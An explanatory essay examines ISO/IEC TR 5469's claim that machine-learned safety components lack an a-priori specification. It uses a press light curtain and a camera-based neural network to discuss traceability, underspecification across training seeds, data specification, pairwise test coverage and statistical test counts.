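# The missing a-priori specification of machine-learned components in ISO/IEC TR 5469

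## What does functional safety use a specification for?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as the sensors, controllers and brakes that stop a machine before it injures someone. In January 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on the use of artificial intelligence in such systems. Subclause 9.2.1 is titled "Non-existence of an a priori specification". An a-priori specification is a written statement of what a component must do, fixed before anyone builds it. The title refers to learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules.

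Functional safety relies unusually heavily on specifications. Plenty of ordinary software has no proper specification, and much of it works well enough. The reasons for functional safety's emphasis are in the field's general standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), which engineers call IEC 61508. Committees have derived more specialised standards from it for cars, process plants and machinery.

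### A light curtain on a press

A light curtain, a set of parallel light beams across a machine's opening, can protect an operator who loads a mechanical press by hand. If a hand breaks a beam while the die is closing, the press has to stop before the hand can reach the die. Stopping the press is a safety function, which in IEC 61508 means a function that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in respect of a specific hazardous event. In the standard's order of preference, such protective devices come after removing the danger by design and before warning the user.

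How fast the press must stop depends on where the curtain stands. ISO 13855, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery — Positioning of Safeguards* (2019), gives the minimum distance S between curtain and danger as

S = K × T + C

where K is the speed of the approaching hand, T is the time from the breaking of the beam to the end of the dangerous movement, and C is an allowance for how far fingers can poke through before the curtain reacts. For a curtain with closely spaced beams, K is 2,000 millimetres per second and C is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, d being the thickness of the smallest object that the curtain is sure to detect. (Above 500 millimetres a designer may use a slower hand.)

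Suppose that d is 14 millimetres, so that C is zero, and that the builder has room to mount the curtain 400 millimetres from the die. A hand covers 400 millimetres in 0.2 seconds, so T can be at most 200 milliseconds. The *Machine Guarding eTool* from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, gives a more lenient hand speed of 63 inches (about 1,600 millimetres) per second. At that speed, a T of 200 milliseconds would require only about 320 millimetres. The hand speed is a number somebody chose, and anyone who disagrees with it can find it and dispute it.

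### From hazard to validation

IEC 61508 arranges the work as a life cycle, a set order of phases from first concept to disposal, with hazard and risk analysis near the start. This analysis, which engineers often call HARA (hazard analysis and risk assessment), identifies what can cause harm and how serious the risk is. For the press, the team writes down that the closing die can crush a hand, that the injury would be permanent, and that the operator's hands are in the opening on every cycle. From this the team derives a safety requirement. If an object at least 14 millimetres thick interrupts the curtain while the die is closing, the press must stop within 200 milliseconds and stay stopped until someone resets it. The requirement also needs a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades for how dependable a safety function must be, with 4 the strictest. Suppose the team settles on SIL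 3.

The engineers then divide up the 200 milliseconds, in this example giving 20 to the curtain, 30 to the controller, and 150 to the clutch and brake. The controller's share becomes a software requirement that the program must cut the signal holding the clutch engaged within 30 milliseconds of the curtain's output switching off. This defines what counts as correct for the program before anyone has written code. In the software part of the standard, IEC also places validation planning before design, so the engineers decide how to judge the program before they design it.

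In the design stage, the designer has the program read the curtain's output every 10 milliseconds and act only when two readings in a row show an interruption, because a single one may be electrical noise. In the worst case, the program waits 10 milliseconds for the first reading and 10 more for the second, and the output takes another 5 to switch. The total is 25 milliseconds, which is under the limit of 30, and a reviewer can check it on paper. The programmer then writes the code and records beside it the number of the requirement it implements. This is part of traceability, which means keeping recorded links in both directions between each requirement and the design, code and tests that address it. An engineer can follow the links forwards to find any requirement that the code doesn't implement, and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for.

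For the module test, a tester feeds the routine an artificial interruption at every point of its 10-millisecond cycle and times the output. A result of 27 milliseconds is a pass and 31 is a failure. The written requirement serves as the test oracle, a source of information for deciding whether a test passed or failed, so the tester does not have to rely on their own opinion.

The checks described so far are verification, which tests whether a product meets its specification. Validation tests whether the system, as specified and built, is safe in its intended use. For the press, this happens on the workshop floor. The team pushes a 14-millimetre rod into the beams and uses a stop-time meter, a device that OSHA describes, to measure how long the press takes to stop. If the operator can reach over the top of the curtain, the press would fail validation even if every component met its specification.

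ISO 13855 defines the detection zone as the zone in which the equipment detects "a specified test piece". The test piece, a rod of known thickness, stands in for a hand, so engineers can measure detection without having to define a hand.

Finally, an assessor judges whether the safety case for the press is sound, and IEC sets minimum levels of independence for assessors. The assessor looks for omissions as well as errors, and can find omissions only if the specification's limits are clear. In ISO 13855, the approach speeds cover walking and reaching, and exclude running, jumping and falling. The standard contains no data specific to children. If the press is going to a school workshop for twelve-year-olds, the assessor can therefore identify the failed premise, which is that the standard's data cover the people near the press.

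### Why software gets methods and not a failure rate

A relay contact in the press can weld shut after years of use, which is a random hardware failure. Engineers know from experience roughly how often such parts fail, so they can calculate a failure rate for the whole assembly and lower it by adding a second relay in series.

Suppose a programmer changes the routine to wait for three readings, to reduce nuisance stops. The controller's worst-case time rises from 25 to 35 milliseconds, so the whole chain takes 205 milliseconds and a fast hand can reach the press before it stops. Every press with the new program has the same defect, and replacing the hardware does not remove it. This is a systematic failure, which means it has a deterministic cause, such as a design error, that only a change to the design, process or documents can remove.

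Safety integrity levels (SILs) quantify how dependable a safety function must be. One scale covers functions that have to act once a year or less, and another covers functions in frequent or continuous use, such as a light curtain on a hand-loaded press.

| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
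| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A rarely used SIL 2 function fails dangerously on fewer than one in a hundred demands. IEC accepts no claim that a single system's dangerous failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

For relays and sensors, an engineer can calculate whether a design falls within its band. This is harder for programs, which fail when they receive inputs that the programmers mishandled, rather than by wearing out. Their failure rate therefore depends on the inputs. Measuring it by running the program and counting failures can take a very long time. If failures come at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), so a tester needs about 3/λ hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below λ. The upper limit for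 SIL 3 is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which requires 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years on one press. A thousand presses would take under three and a half years, provided the program did not change during that time. Even where the hours are available, using statistics to evaluate safety software remains controversial, as Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*.

IEC 61508 acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but the same passage allows a developer who has met all the requirements of the standard to claim the target failure rate. For software, those requirements consist largely of prescribed methods for specifying, designing, reviewing and testing, and the standard grades these methods by how dependable the software has to be.

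The justification for the prescribed methods is industrial experience, which is weaker than a measurement. Most of these methods involve comparing something with a document: design with requirements, code with design, and test results with both. If the specification is missing, an engineer cannot make the comparisons that depend on it and has no measured failure rate to use instead.

### A camera in place of the curtain

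A camera could replace the curtain, with a neural network that must stop the machine when a person is near. ISO 13855 already counts certain vision systems among its safeguards, so the camera itself is not the problem. Much of the earlier work also still applies, because the die can still crush a hand, a time limit still follows from speed and distance, and the camera's electronics have failure rates like any others.

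The difficulty starts with the software requirement, "Within 30 milliseconds of a person entering the zone, cut the signal." Its wording is much like the sentence about the curtain, but the curtain's output is either on or off, while a person in an image may be upright, crouching, half hidden by a pallet or wearing the same grey as the wall. No single test object can represent all of these cases as the rod does for the curtain. Developers instead collect images, have people label the ones that contain a person, and let training adjust a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. A tester can still compare the network's output with the label on any one image, but a reviewer has no calculation to check on paper, and no particular weight corresponds to a particular requirement.

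Clause 5 of TR 5469 describes functions of this kind as "less specification-driven and more driven by observation of the data". The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the report word for word as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows the difficulty outside the factory. Ladkin recounts that an experimental Uber vehicle sensed a woman walking her bicycle across the road, but its classification of her kept changing in the five seconds before it hit her. Uber had also disabled the braking system that Volvo had built into the car, so the classifier was not the only fault. It is hard to name a written requirement that the changing classification violated. But an engineer can write a rule to brake for any object in the vehicle's path, whatever its class, and that rule might have saved her. One accident does not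 make clear how much of the problem such rules could cover.

### What kind of document TR 5469 is

TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), comes mainly from AI specialists. According to its foreword, the responsible body is JTC 1/SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. The subcommittee worked in liaison with the functional safety specialists who maintain the software part of IEC 61508, according to *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a workshop presentation about the draft by Egawa and Mariani (2022). They expected publication in summer 2023, and the first edition appeared in January 2024.

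ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers three cases. The first is AI inside a safety function, such as the network that decides when to stop the press. The second is a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, such as a light curtain around a robot steered by a neural network. The third is the use of AI to design and develop safety functions, for instance to write the controller's code. The missing specification matters most for the network that stops the press. The light curtain still has a written requirement, whatever steers the robot.

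Standards usually contain normative clauses, which anyone claiming conformity must fulfil, and informative ones, which only offer guidance. TR 5469 is entirely informative, so nobody has to follow any of it. Ladkin cautions that outsiders may not care about this distinction, and writes that courts and other organisations take both kinds of IEC document as guidance to how the profession thinks things should be done. He is critical of the report, finding that its general picture of an AI system cannot accommodate adaptive flight control, so he has no interest in exaggerating its authority. He names no court case, so it is unclear how often this has happened. Still, a court looking for an international view in early 2024 would have had few alternatives, because mature functional safety standards did not then deal with AI, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, and some explicitly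 prohibited it.

The first edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 has not yet been replaced. The British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed it as current in August 2026, and the American National Standards Institute's shop shows no amendments or corrections to it. A successor series, TS 22440, was in draft in spring 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on its third part.

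## Why does the report say that learned components have no specification?

Subclause 9.2.1 attributes the missing specification to the way developers train a network. They choose training data and usually a loss function, which scores how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this choice "is replacing the definition of a formalized specification of operational behaviour". Training data contain no separate statements of what the component must do, so engineers cannot trace a particular aspect of its behaviour to one. That information is only implicit, spread across all the examples. The subcommittee concludes that this impairs verification, validation and estimates of the component's uncertainty. It adds that the data may also be biased or incomplete. Despite its heading, the subclause cites two 2019 papers, by Fischer and colleagues and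 by Banks and Ashmore, about giving learned components requirements.

The idea that learned components have no specification is older than TR 5469. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the functional safety standard for road vehicles. That standard assumes that developers fully specify a component's behaviour and can check each stage of the design against the specification. They argued that using a training set in place of a specification breaks this assumption because a training set is always incomplete. They credit Spanfelner and colleagues with pointing out the assumption in a 2012 paper on driver assistance.

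### What training fixes

Take the camera that guards the press. Let x₁ to xₙ be the training images and y₁ to yₙ their labels, 1 for "person" and 0 for "no person". Let f_θ(x) be the score that the network gives image x when its weights have the values θ. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)]

where ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch between score and label. Only the n training images appear in this formula. Two networks that give the same scores on all n images have the same average loss, whatever they do with any other image.

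The labels constrain the network's output to some extent on images very close to the training images, because the network's score changes gradually as the pixels change. Suppose the press stops when the score is above 0.5, and one training image scores 0.9. Suppose also that the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance between images. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences in pixel brightness, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. The score then stays above 0.5 for every image closer than 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. If the person takes half a step and 2,500 pixels change by 0.1 each, the new image is √(2,500 × 0.1²) = 5 units away. This is 25 times the 0.2 limit, so the label on the first image does not guarantee that the press will stop for the new one.

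Networks usually do much better than this worst case. Developers measure how much better by testing on images that they kept out of training. But the result is an average over images from the same source as the training images, and it can hide failures on a rare group. If wheelchair users appear in 5 of 10,000 test images, a network that misses all five can still score 99.95%.

The subcommittee doesn't explain why the evaluation of uncertainty suffers too, but the reason is easy to infer. To estimate a failure rate, an engineer needs a rule for what counts as a failure and a description of the inputs the system will meet. A good specification contains both. Labels give the rule only for the labelled images, and a data set describes the inputs only as far as it matches what the system will meet in the workshop.

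### The pedestrian in a wheelchair

In Annex A of TR 5469, the subcommittee comments on how each technique in the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. It gives the safety goal of detecting every pedestrian on the road as an example of a requirement that is hard to write, and asks how anyone can define all the possible cases, such as a person in a wheelchair.

Suppose a team starts with "a person upright on two legs". This leaves out wheelchair users, so the team adds "or seated in a wheeled chair". Someone then thinks of a man sitting on the kerb, a child lying in the road and a woman half hidden by her bicycle. The team could replace the list with "any human being who is not inside a vehicle". That covers everyone, but it gives a programmer nothing to compute from pixels, and a tester can apply it only by looking at the picture and judging.

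Salay and colleagues suggest that perception of this kind may be "inherently unspecifiable". They cite psychological evidence that rules capture human categories only in part and that examples are needed for the rest. On their account, the complete specification is missing before training begins, and its absence is a reason to use machine learning. A hand-written pedestrian detector would also lack a complete specification. Conversely, if developers train a network to reproduce a known formula, the formula is its specification. Much of what the heading of 9.2.1 attributes to machine learning therefore comes from the task. The subcommittee comes close to conceding this in subclause 8.4.1, where it notes that AI systems often work in environments too complex for people to describe fully, and that their development may begin with vague goals.

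The definition of a safety function depends on the specification, so according to 8.4.1 a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety. If two engineers disagree about whether the press should stop for someone leaning on the guard rail, they will count different numbers of dangerous failures on the same machine and may disagree about whether it meets SIL 3.

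Still, "non-existence" is too strong. Salay and colleagues observe that a learned component has several levels of specification. "Identify pedestrians" is abstract, but it is complete and engineers can trace it to a hazard. At a lower level, developers can specify what data they need and check the data against that specification. Engineers can also verify the press network's 30-millisecond limit as they would for any other program. The network lacks a specification between the goal and the data. This would be a statement, fixed before training, that determines for any image the camera can deliver whether the press must stop, and that engineers can divide into parts and test separately. The phrase "formalized specification of operational behaviour" describes this gap better than the heading does.

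As a counter-example to the wheelchair, the subcommittee cites IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1, which cover sensors that protect people from machinery. These standards define person detection in a way that engineers can break down and trace. They can require that a certain number of pixels return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever technology produces the value. As with the rod in the light curtain test, a physical quantity stands in for the person. This is enough where the machine may stop for anything of that size. If workpieces of the same size regularly pass through the zone, the system has to tell them from people, and a pixel count is no longer enough.

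### Tracing a requirement to a network

In subclause 8.1.2, the subcommittee writes that a model without its parameters contains little knowledge of the application's goals and resembles a compiler or a software library. Engineers can often check this part of the component with the existing principles of IEC 61508. The knowledge of the application is in the parameters, which in a neural network are mainly the weights.

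The difficulty in 9.2.1 concerns learned parameters too complex for anyone to understand, as in most neural networks. A straight line fitted to a press's measured stopping times has only two parameters, and an engineer can read and check both. If engineers can analyse and verify the parameters after training, the subcommittee allows Class I, its grade for AI technology that existing safety standards can cover.

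Such a network mixes the mitigations for different hazards. In conventional design, as 9.2.2 describes it, each risk from the HARA has its own mitigation, and engineers try to keep the mitigations from interfering so that they can verify each one separately. Suppose the press network misses kneeling people and the team adds 2,000 images of them to the training data. Retraining can change every weight, and the team cannot tell from the new images how well the network now detects people in grey clothes, so it has to test for every risk again.

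Subclause 9.2.3 is about the tests themselves, which can follow the structure of the problem or the structure of the program. In ordinary software, these structures roughly match. For example, "two readings in a row" is one condition in the design of the light curtain's controller and one branch in its code. Neural networks typically have no such branches. They do much the same arithmetic on every image, so a single test image can execute nearly every line of code. A tester could therefore report 100% coverage and still know almost nothing about how well the network detects pedestrians.

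Annex A seems to contradict clause 9, because in 13 of its 14 rows on traceability the subcommittee calls the measure applicable to AI without reservation. The exception is the row that mentions a wheelchair. Formally there is no conflict, because a note limits the annex to Class I elements, while clause 9 is about Class II, the grade for technology that existing standards cover only in part. But the subcommittee comments on trained models throughout the annex, so the boundary between the two classes is unclear.

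If a conventional controller has five requirements, each linked to its own routine, an engineer who changes one requirement knows which routine to check. With a network, all five requirements link to the same block of weights. The record is complete, but an engineer can't use it to narrow the search or to find behaviour that no requirement calls for. Links between requirements and tests remain more useful. An engineer can link "detect kneeling people" to a set of images of kneeling people, and a poor result on those images is evidence that the network doesn't meet the requirement.

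The 2017 analysis by Salay and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It found that about 40% of the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units did not apply to machine learning at all. Most of those that applied unchanged were black-box techniques, in which the tester looks only at inputs and outputs. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), proposed adaptations for each requirement in the software part of the standard.

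### One recipe, many networks

Data and a loss function do not really replace a specification, because training twice with the same data and loss often produces two components that behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Such models may behave very differently on other data.

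One of their simpler examples is an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.5 and D = 5, the growth rate is 0.3 per day, and with β = 0.4 and D = 10, it is also 0.3. Early case counts therefore cannot distinguish the two. Yet in the standard epidemic model, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second.

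For image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another collection, varying only the random choices in its final training. They tested all the copies on ordinary photos, artificially degraded photos, and ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in unusual settings.

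| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT, mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2 points) | 52.0% (0.5 points) |

The copies score almost the same on ordinary photos. On pixelated photos, the spread between ResNet-50 copies is more than twenty times as large, and a copy's score on ordinary photos did little to predict its score on degraded ones. But the average fell by 56 points, far more than the spread of 2.4. A press owner would worry first that every copy does badly on unfamiliar images, and only then about which copy is in the machine.

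The same team found the effect in ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from training (p = 0.007), although that test had only 287 images.

These networks are old now, and later work has both narrowed and extended the finding. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) attributes differences between seeds on an ordinary test set mostly to the limited size of the set. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found no differences beyond chance on ordinary ImageNet photos. The real differences appear when the test data differ from the training data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), the spread between seeds of a speech model was 1.1% of the mean word error rate on easy speech from the training domain and 18.6% on Common Voice, a collection from outside it. The seed that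 did best on the familiar speech did worst on Common Voice, but the whole experiment had only about a dozen training runs, so that reversal could be luck.

Models can also reach the same answer for different reasons, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes from disagreement about the answer. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) examines this in models that predict actions in driving scenes, and warns against assuming that each prediction has a single true explanation. An engineer who understands why one network brakes may have to repeat the analysis for the next. Developers can reduce disagreement about answers, for instance by giving up some accuracy, as *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes, but someone still has to decide which answers are right.

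So 9.2.1, if anything, overstates how far the training data determine a network's behaviour, since part of that behaviour depends on the seed even when the data and loss function are fixed. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by freezing one trained network and testing it, but after the next retraining, the old test results apply to a network that is no longer in use. Salay and colleagues warned in 2017 that this instability makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

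### Flight controllers and vague domains

Ladkin disputes the argument's assumptions about what an AI system is, using adaptive flight control as his test case. In the 1990s NASA flew an MD-11 airliner on engine thrust alone, with a neural network translating the pilots' usual control inputs into thrust commands. The network was trained beforehand and kept adapting during flight.

He quotes the subcommittee's description of AI as a combination of "an algorithm and a model", in which the model holds the knowledge and the algorithm uses it, for example to make a prediction. He argues that a flight controller doesn't fit this description, because it doesn't query a model and it issues commands to the engines rather than making predictions. It also differs from a software library that contains little knowledge of the application, because it embodies that knowledge and plays a major part in the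 aircraft's safety.

The published 8.1.2 is worded differently. Ladkin seems to have worked from an earlier draft, and at one point he calls the document "the draft TR". In the published text, the pair is a model and its parameters. The parameters hold the knowledge, and the model uses them to compute an output from the inputs. A neural flight controller fits this description well enough, with its weights as the parameters and thrust commands as the output. The objections about queries and software libraries therefore don't apply to the published text. The objection about predictions was already weak, because prediction was only an example, as he acknowledges.

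Two of Ladkin's points still hold. The subcommittee still does not define "algorithm" among its terms, and Ladkin found two competing definitions in the IEC's own vocabulary. More seriously, the published text does not properly cover a controller that learns in flight. The classification table in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition allows only offline learning during development for AI inside a safety function, and the general diagram of an AI system leaves out feedback loops. His conclusion about adaptive control therefore holds, but on narrower grounds than he gave. Such a controller is also the hardest case for clause 9.2.1, because some of the data that replace its specification arrive after the assessment.

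Ladkin replaces the subcommittee's account with three concepts. A domain is vague if questions about it lack definite real-world answers. A model is accurate if its answers match the real ones. It is traceable, in his sense, if it can produce on request a chain of reasoning that justifies an answer. This differs from traceability as a recorded link between requirements and code. A model can be accurate even in a vague domain. For example, whether a medical scan looks "normal" is a vague question, but a network may answer it accurately, as judged by experts and by what later happens to the patients.

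In the pedestrian example, this is clearer than saying that a specification is missing. The vagueness is in the word "pedestrian", and engineers can still measure accuracy wherever people agree on the right answer. People will agree about the wheelchair user, but perhaps not about a shape behind a frosted window. Ladkin leaves open how to convert this accuracy into the risk terms that functional safety standards use.

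## What does the report offer in place of a specification?

TR 5469's substitute for a specification depends on what the AI does and how well engineers can deal with its technology, so the first step is to classify the AI. In clause 6, TR 5469 gives each use of AI a usage level from A1 to D, according to how directly it affects a safety function. The examples below apply the levels to the press.

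| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example on the press |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to stop the press |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network reports that the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that decides automatically | An AI tool writes the code that stops the press |
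| B2 | Only in development, for a function that makes no automated decisions | An AI tool writes the code for the lens warning |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network steers a loading robot, so hands enter the opening less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network on a separate computer predicts when the die will wear out |

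The other grade is the AI technology class. Developers can apply existing safety standards to Class I technology at every usage level. For Class II at levels A1 to C, they also need the additional methods that clauses 8 to 11 describe. For Class III at those levels, the subcommittee knew of no adequate methods in 2024. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class.

The network that stops the press is at level A1. It belongs in Class II if developers can find methods that give it the properties it needs, such as robustness, and reduce the risk enough. But in both worked examples in Annex B, the subcommittee assigns Class II as soon as it has found candidate methods, before anyone has measured how much they reduce the risk. ISO/IEC has set aside Part 3 of the successor series, TS 22440, for further application examples.

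In 2022, while the scheme was still a draft, two researchers from the German accident insurers' safety institute criticised both of its grades in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, a German commission that represents workplace safety in standardisation. They objected that usage levels ignore the risk of the whole application. A network that stops a machine is at A1 whether the machine can bruise a finger or kill someone. They also objected that the class depends only on compliance with functional safety standards, even though the report was written because those standards don't cover AI. They thought the properties of AI systems in clause 8 would be a better basis.

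The published text answers the objection about classes better than the one about risk. A note calls the clause 8 factors highly relevant to the classification, and in Annex B the subcommittee draws on them before it assigns a class. But the risk of the application still affects neither grade. It matters afterwards, because a Class II component must also satisfy the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards, which include the SIL. Two networks with the same grades may therefore need very different amounts of evidence.

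### Specifying the data

Engineers can analyse a Class II network after training until they understand it well enough to treat it as Class I, or they can rewrite its rules as ordinary software. Current techniques give only partial explanations. A heat map can show which parts of an image influenced a decision, and might reveal that the press network reacts to the operator's shadow rather than the operator. The subcommittee warns in 9.6 that explaining a network's middle layers is not enough to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate the explanation.

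Most of 9.3 is therefore about judging a network indirectly, from how developers built and tested it. They first define the operational domain, the bounded set of conditions in which the press will work. Then they describe each risk from the HARA as a set of data attributes. For example, "the camera misses a kneeling person" might become posture, clothing, lighting, obstruction and distance. The data have to meet four criteria:

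- (a) Every safety-relevant scenario in the HARA has data. The press team has images of kneeling people.
- (b) The test data cover all reasonable variations of each risky situation. People kneel in grey and in white, near the die and far from it.
- (c) The test data for each situation are numerous and diverse enough. The kneeling people are not all the same two colleagues.
- (d) The results are stable under changes that a person would consider irrelevant. A slightly brighter lamp does not change the output.

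The attribute list is written and fixed before training, so it supplies part of what 9.2.1 describes as missing. But it specifies only the evidence, not the behaviour. The subcommittee acknowledges that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour for each risk.

For criterion (d), one of the most demanding measures is the maximum safe radius, how far an image can change in any direction before the network's answer may change. The press image in the earlier calculation had a guaranteed radius of 0.2, while half a step by the operator changed the image by 5. A radius of that size gives some protection against sensor noise, but engineers still have to test whether the network answers correctly when the operator moves.

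Annex B applies this approach to a car's camera. The subcommittee lists "specifiability" among the properties that the network needs, and asks how to specify a pedestrian's appearance in an image. In response, it offers a specification of the data set and a labelling policy. The specification covers the amount of data, the object classes, the weather, the region and the background. The policy covers matters such as partly hidden objects and the number of annotators. In the example, two people label every image independently, and a third labels a random 10%. However, they label lane boundaries, and the question about pedestrians remains unanswered.

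A labelling policy can still serve as a partial specification. If the rule is to label a person whenever a head or hand is visible, a tester knows that the network must find a man whose hand is visible but whose body is hidden behind a pallet. When two annotators disagree about such an image, they have found a gap in the rule before anyone uses the network. But if they misread the rule in the same way, their labels agree and the mistake enters both the training and test data.

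Annex B comes closer to a real specification in its example of a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. The robot's protective stop uses a neural network to estimate the distance to whatever each camera pixel shows. Ordinary software turns the distances into a 3D view and stops the motor if something is too close. The network is at level A1 and in Class II, like the one on the press, but it does not have to recognise people, and engineers can measure the correct distance. The subcommittee can therefore ask developers to define a "correct" output and to trace the network's requirements to existing standards for safety sensors. The network may still misjudge the distance to an unusual object, such as a glass panel, and testers will notice only if their data include such an object.

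Preparing the data and describing the domain can take longer than planned. In safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains that ended in March 2025, a team developed a safety concept for detecting people and large obstacles on the track and classified an example under TR 5469. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß report in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* that the project took 39 months instead of 36, partly because of late test data and extra work on a specification for describing operational domains in rail. The team aimed to show how a safety argument could work and did not attempt a complete one.

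### Sixteen cases out of 1,024

An attribute list soon has more combinations than anyone can test. Annex C suggests a solution from software testing, drawing mainly on the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). In the lowest of its three tiers, developers need some data for each attribute linked to a major risk. In the middle tier, they generally need pairwise coverage, in which every value of one attribute appears with every value of every other attribute. In the top tier, they set a standard for each risk, which may include all combinations of three values. Annex C does not map the tiers to SILs.

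Suppose the press team has five attributes with four values each, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Each of the ten pairs of attributes has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so the team has to cover 160 value pairs. One test case covers ten of them, so 16 cases are enough if no value pair occurs twice. The table below shows such a set. Each cell is one case, and its three digits give the lighting, the obstruction and the distance, each from 1 to 4.

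| | Grey clothes | Blue clothes | White clothes | Orange clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 | 3 3 3 | 4 4 4 |
| Bending | 2 3 4 | 1 4 3 | 4 1 2 | 3 2 1 |
| Kneeling | 3 4 2 | 4 3 1 | 1 2 4 | 2 1 3 |
| Lying | 4 2 3 | 3 1 4 | 2 4 1 | 1 3 2 |

Only one of the 16 test cases has a person kneeling in grey, and it uses lighting 3. If lighting 3 is glare and lighting 4 is near darkness, no case has a person kneeling in grey in near darkness, although every pair of those three values appears in some case. The 16 cases cover 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values and 16 of the 1,024 full combinations.

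A reflective floor that nobody put on the list may not appear either. Annex C partly addresses this in its upper tiers, where developers check each case for bias in other attributes and can use feature extraction to look for unexpected correlations. If they cannot find enough training data for a case, they may loosen the coverage standard, as long as they check the case in system integration tests. This coverage standard is weaker than a specification fixed in advance, because developers can loosen it once they know what data they have.

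### How many tests without a failure?

Pairwise coverage requires only one image per case. In 9.5 the subcommittee derives the size of the test set from a target failure rate and a confidence level. At 95% confidence and with no failures, the number of independent tests needed is about 3 divided by the target rate, as with failure-free hours. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests, or about 4,740 if the test plan tolerates one failure.

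This holds only if the tests are independent and resemble actual use. Three thousand consecutive frames from a camera that takes 30 per second are not independent, because they cover only 100 seconds, perhaps of one person. A network can also meet the target while failing a rare group. The network in the earlier example misses every wheelchair user but scores 99.95%, so it fails on only 1 image in 2,000.

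In 10.2.5, the subcommittee proposes testing rare events with serious consequences more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. The raw failure count then no longer estimates the failure rate in use, so the team has to weight each group by how often it occurs in use. If the team instead applied the 1-in-1,000 target to each of the 16 pairwise cases, it would need about 48,000 independent images. Simulation can produce that many, and it can label each one correctly because the software placed the person in the scene. The subcommittee also asks developers to verify and validate the simulator, since the statistics are reliable only to the extent that its images resemble the real camera's.

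The subcommittee cites Braband and Schäbe (2020), *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, as an example of such an analysis. Braband and Schäbe treat an AI system as an ordinary mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour, and give it part of the failure budget that normally covers random hardware failures. Besides counting failure-free hours, they want assessors to analyse the model, including whether it agrees with proven scientific theory. No such theory describes what a person looks like in an image, so the argument for the press network would have to rely more on the test counts.

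At the end of 10.2.5, the subcommittee allows statistics in the justification for both Class II and Class III. This conflicts with the classification table, which lists no adequate methods for Class III outside level D. If statistics were enough to justify a component, it would meet the definition of Class II, and if they were not, mentioning Class III there would achieve nothing. A manufacturer would be wise to follow the table, because the subcommittee also concedes in 10.2.5 that testing provides no hard upper bound on the error rate.

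### Moving the specification to another part

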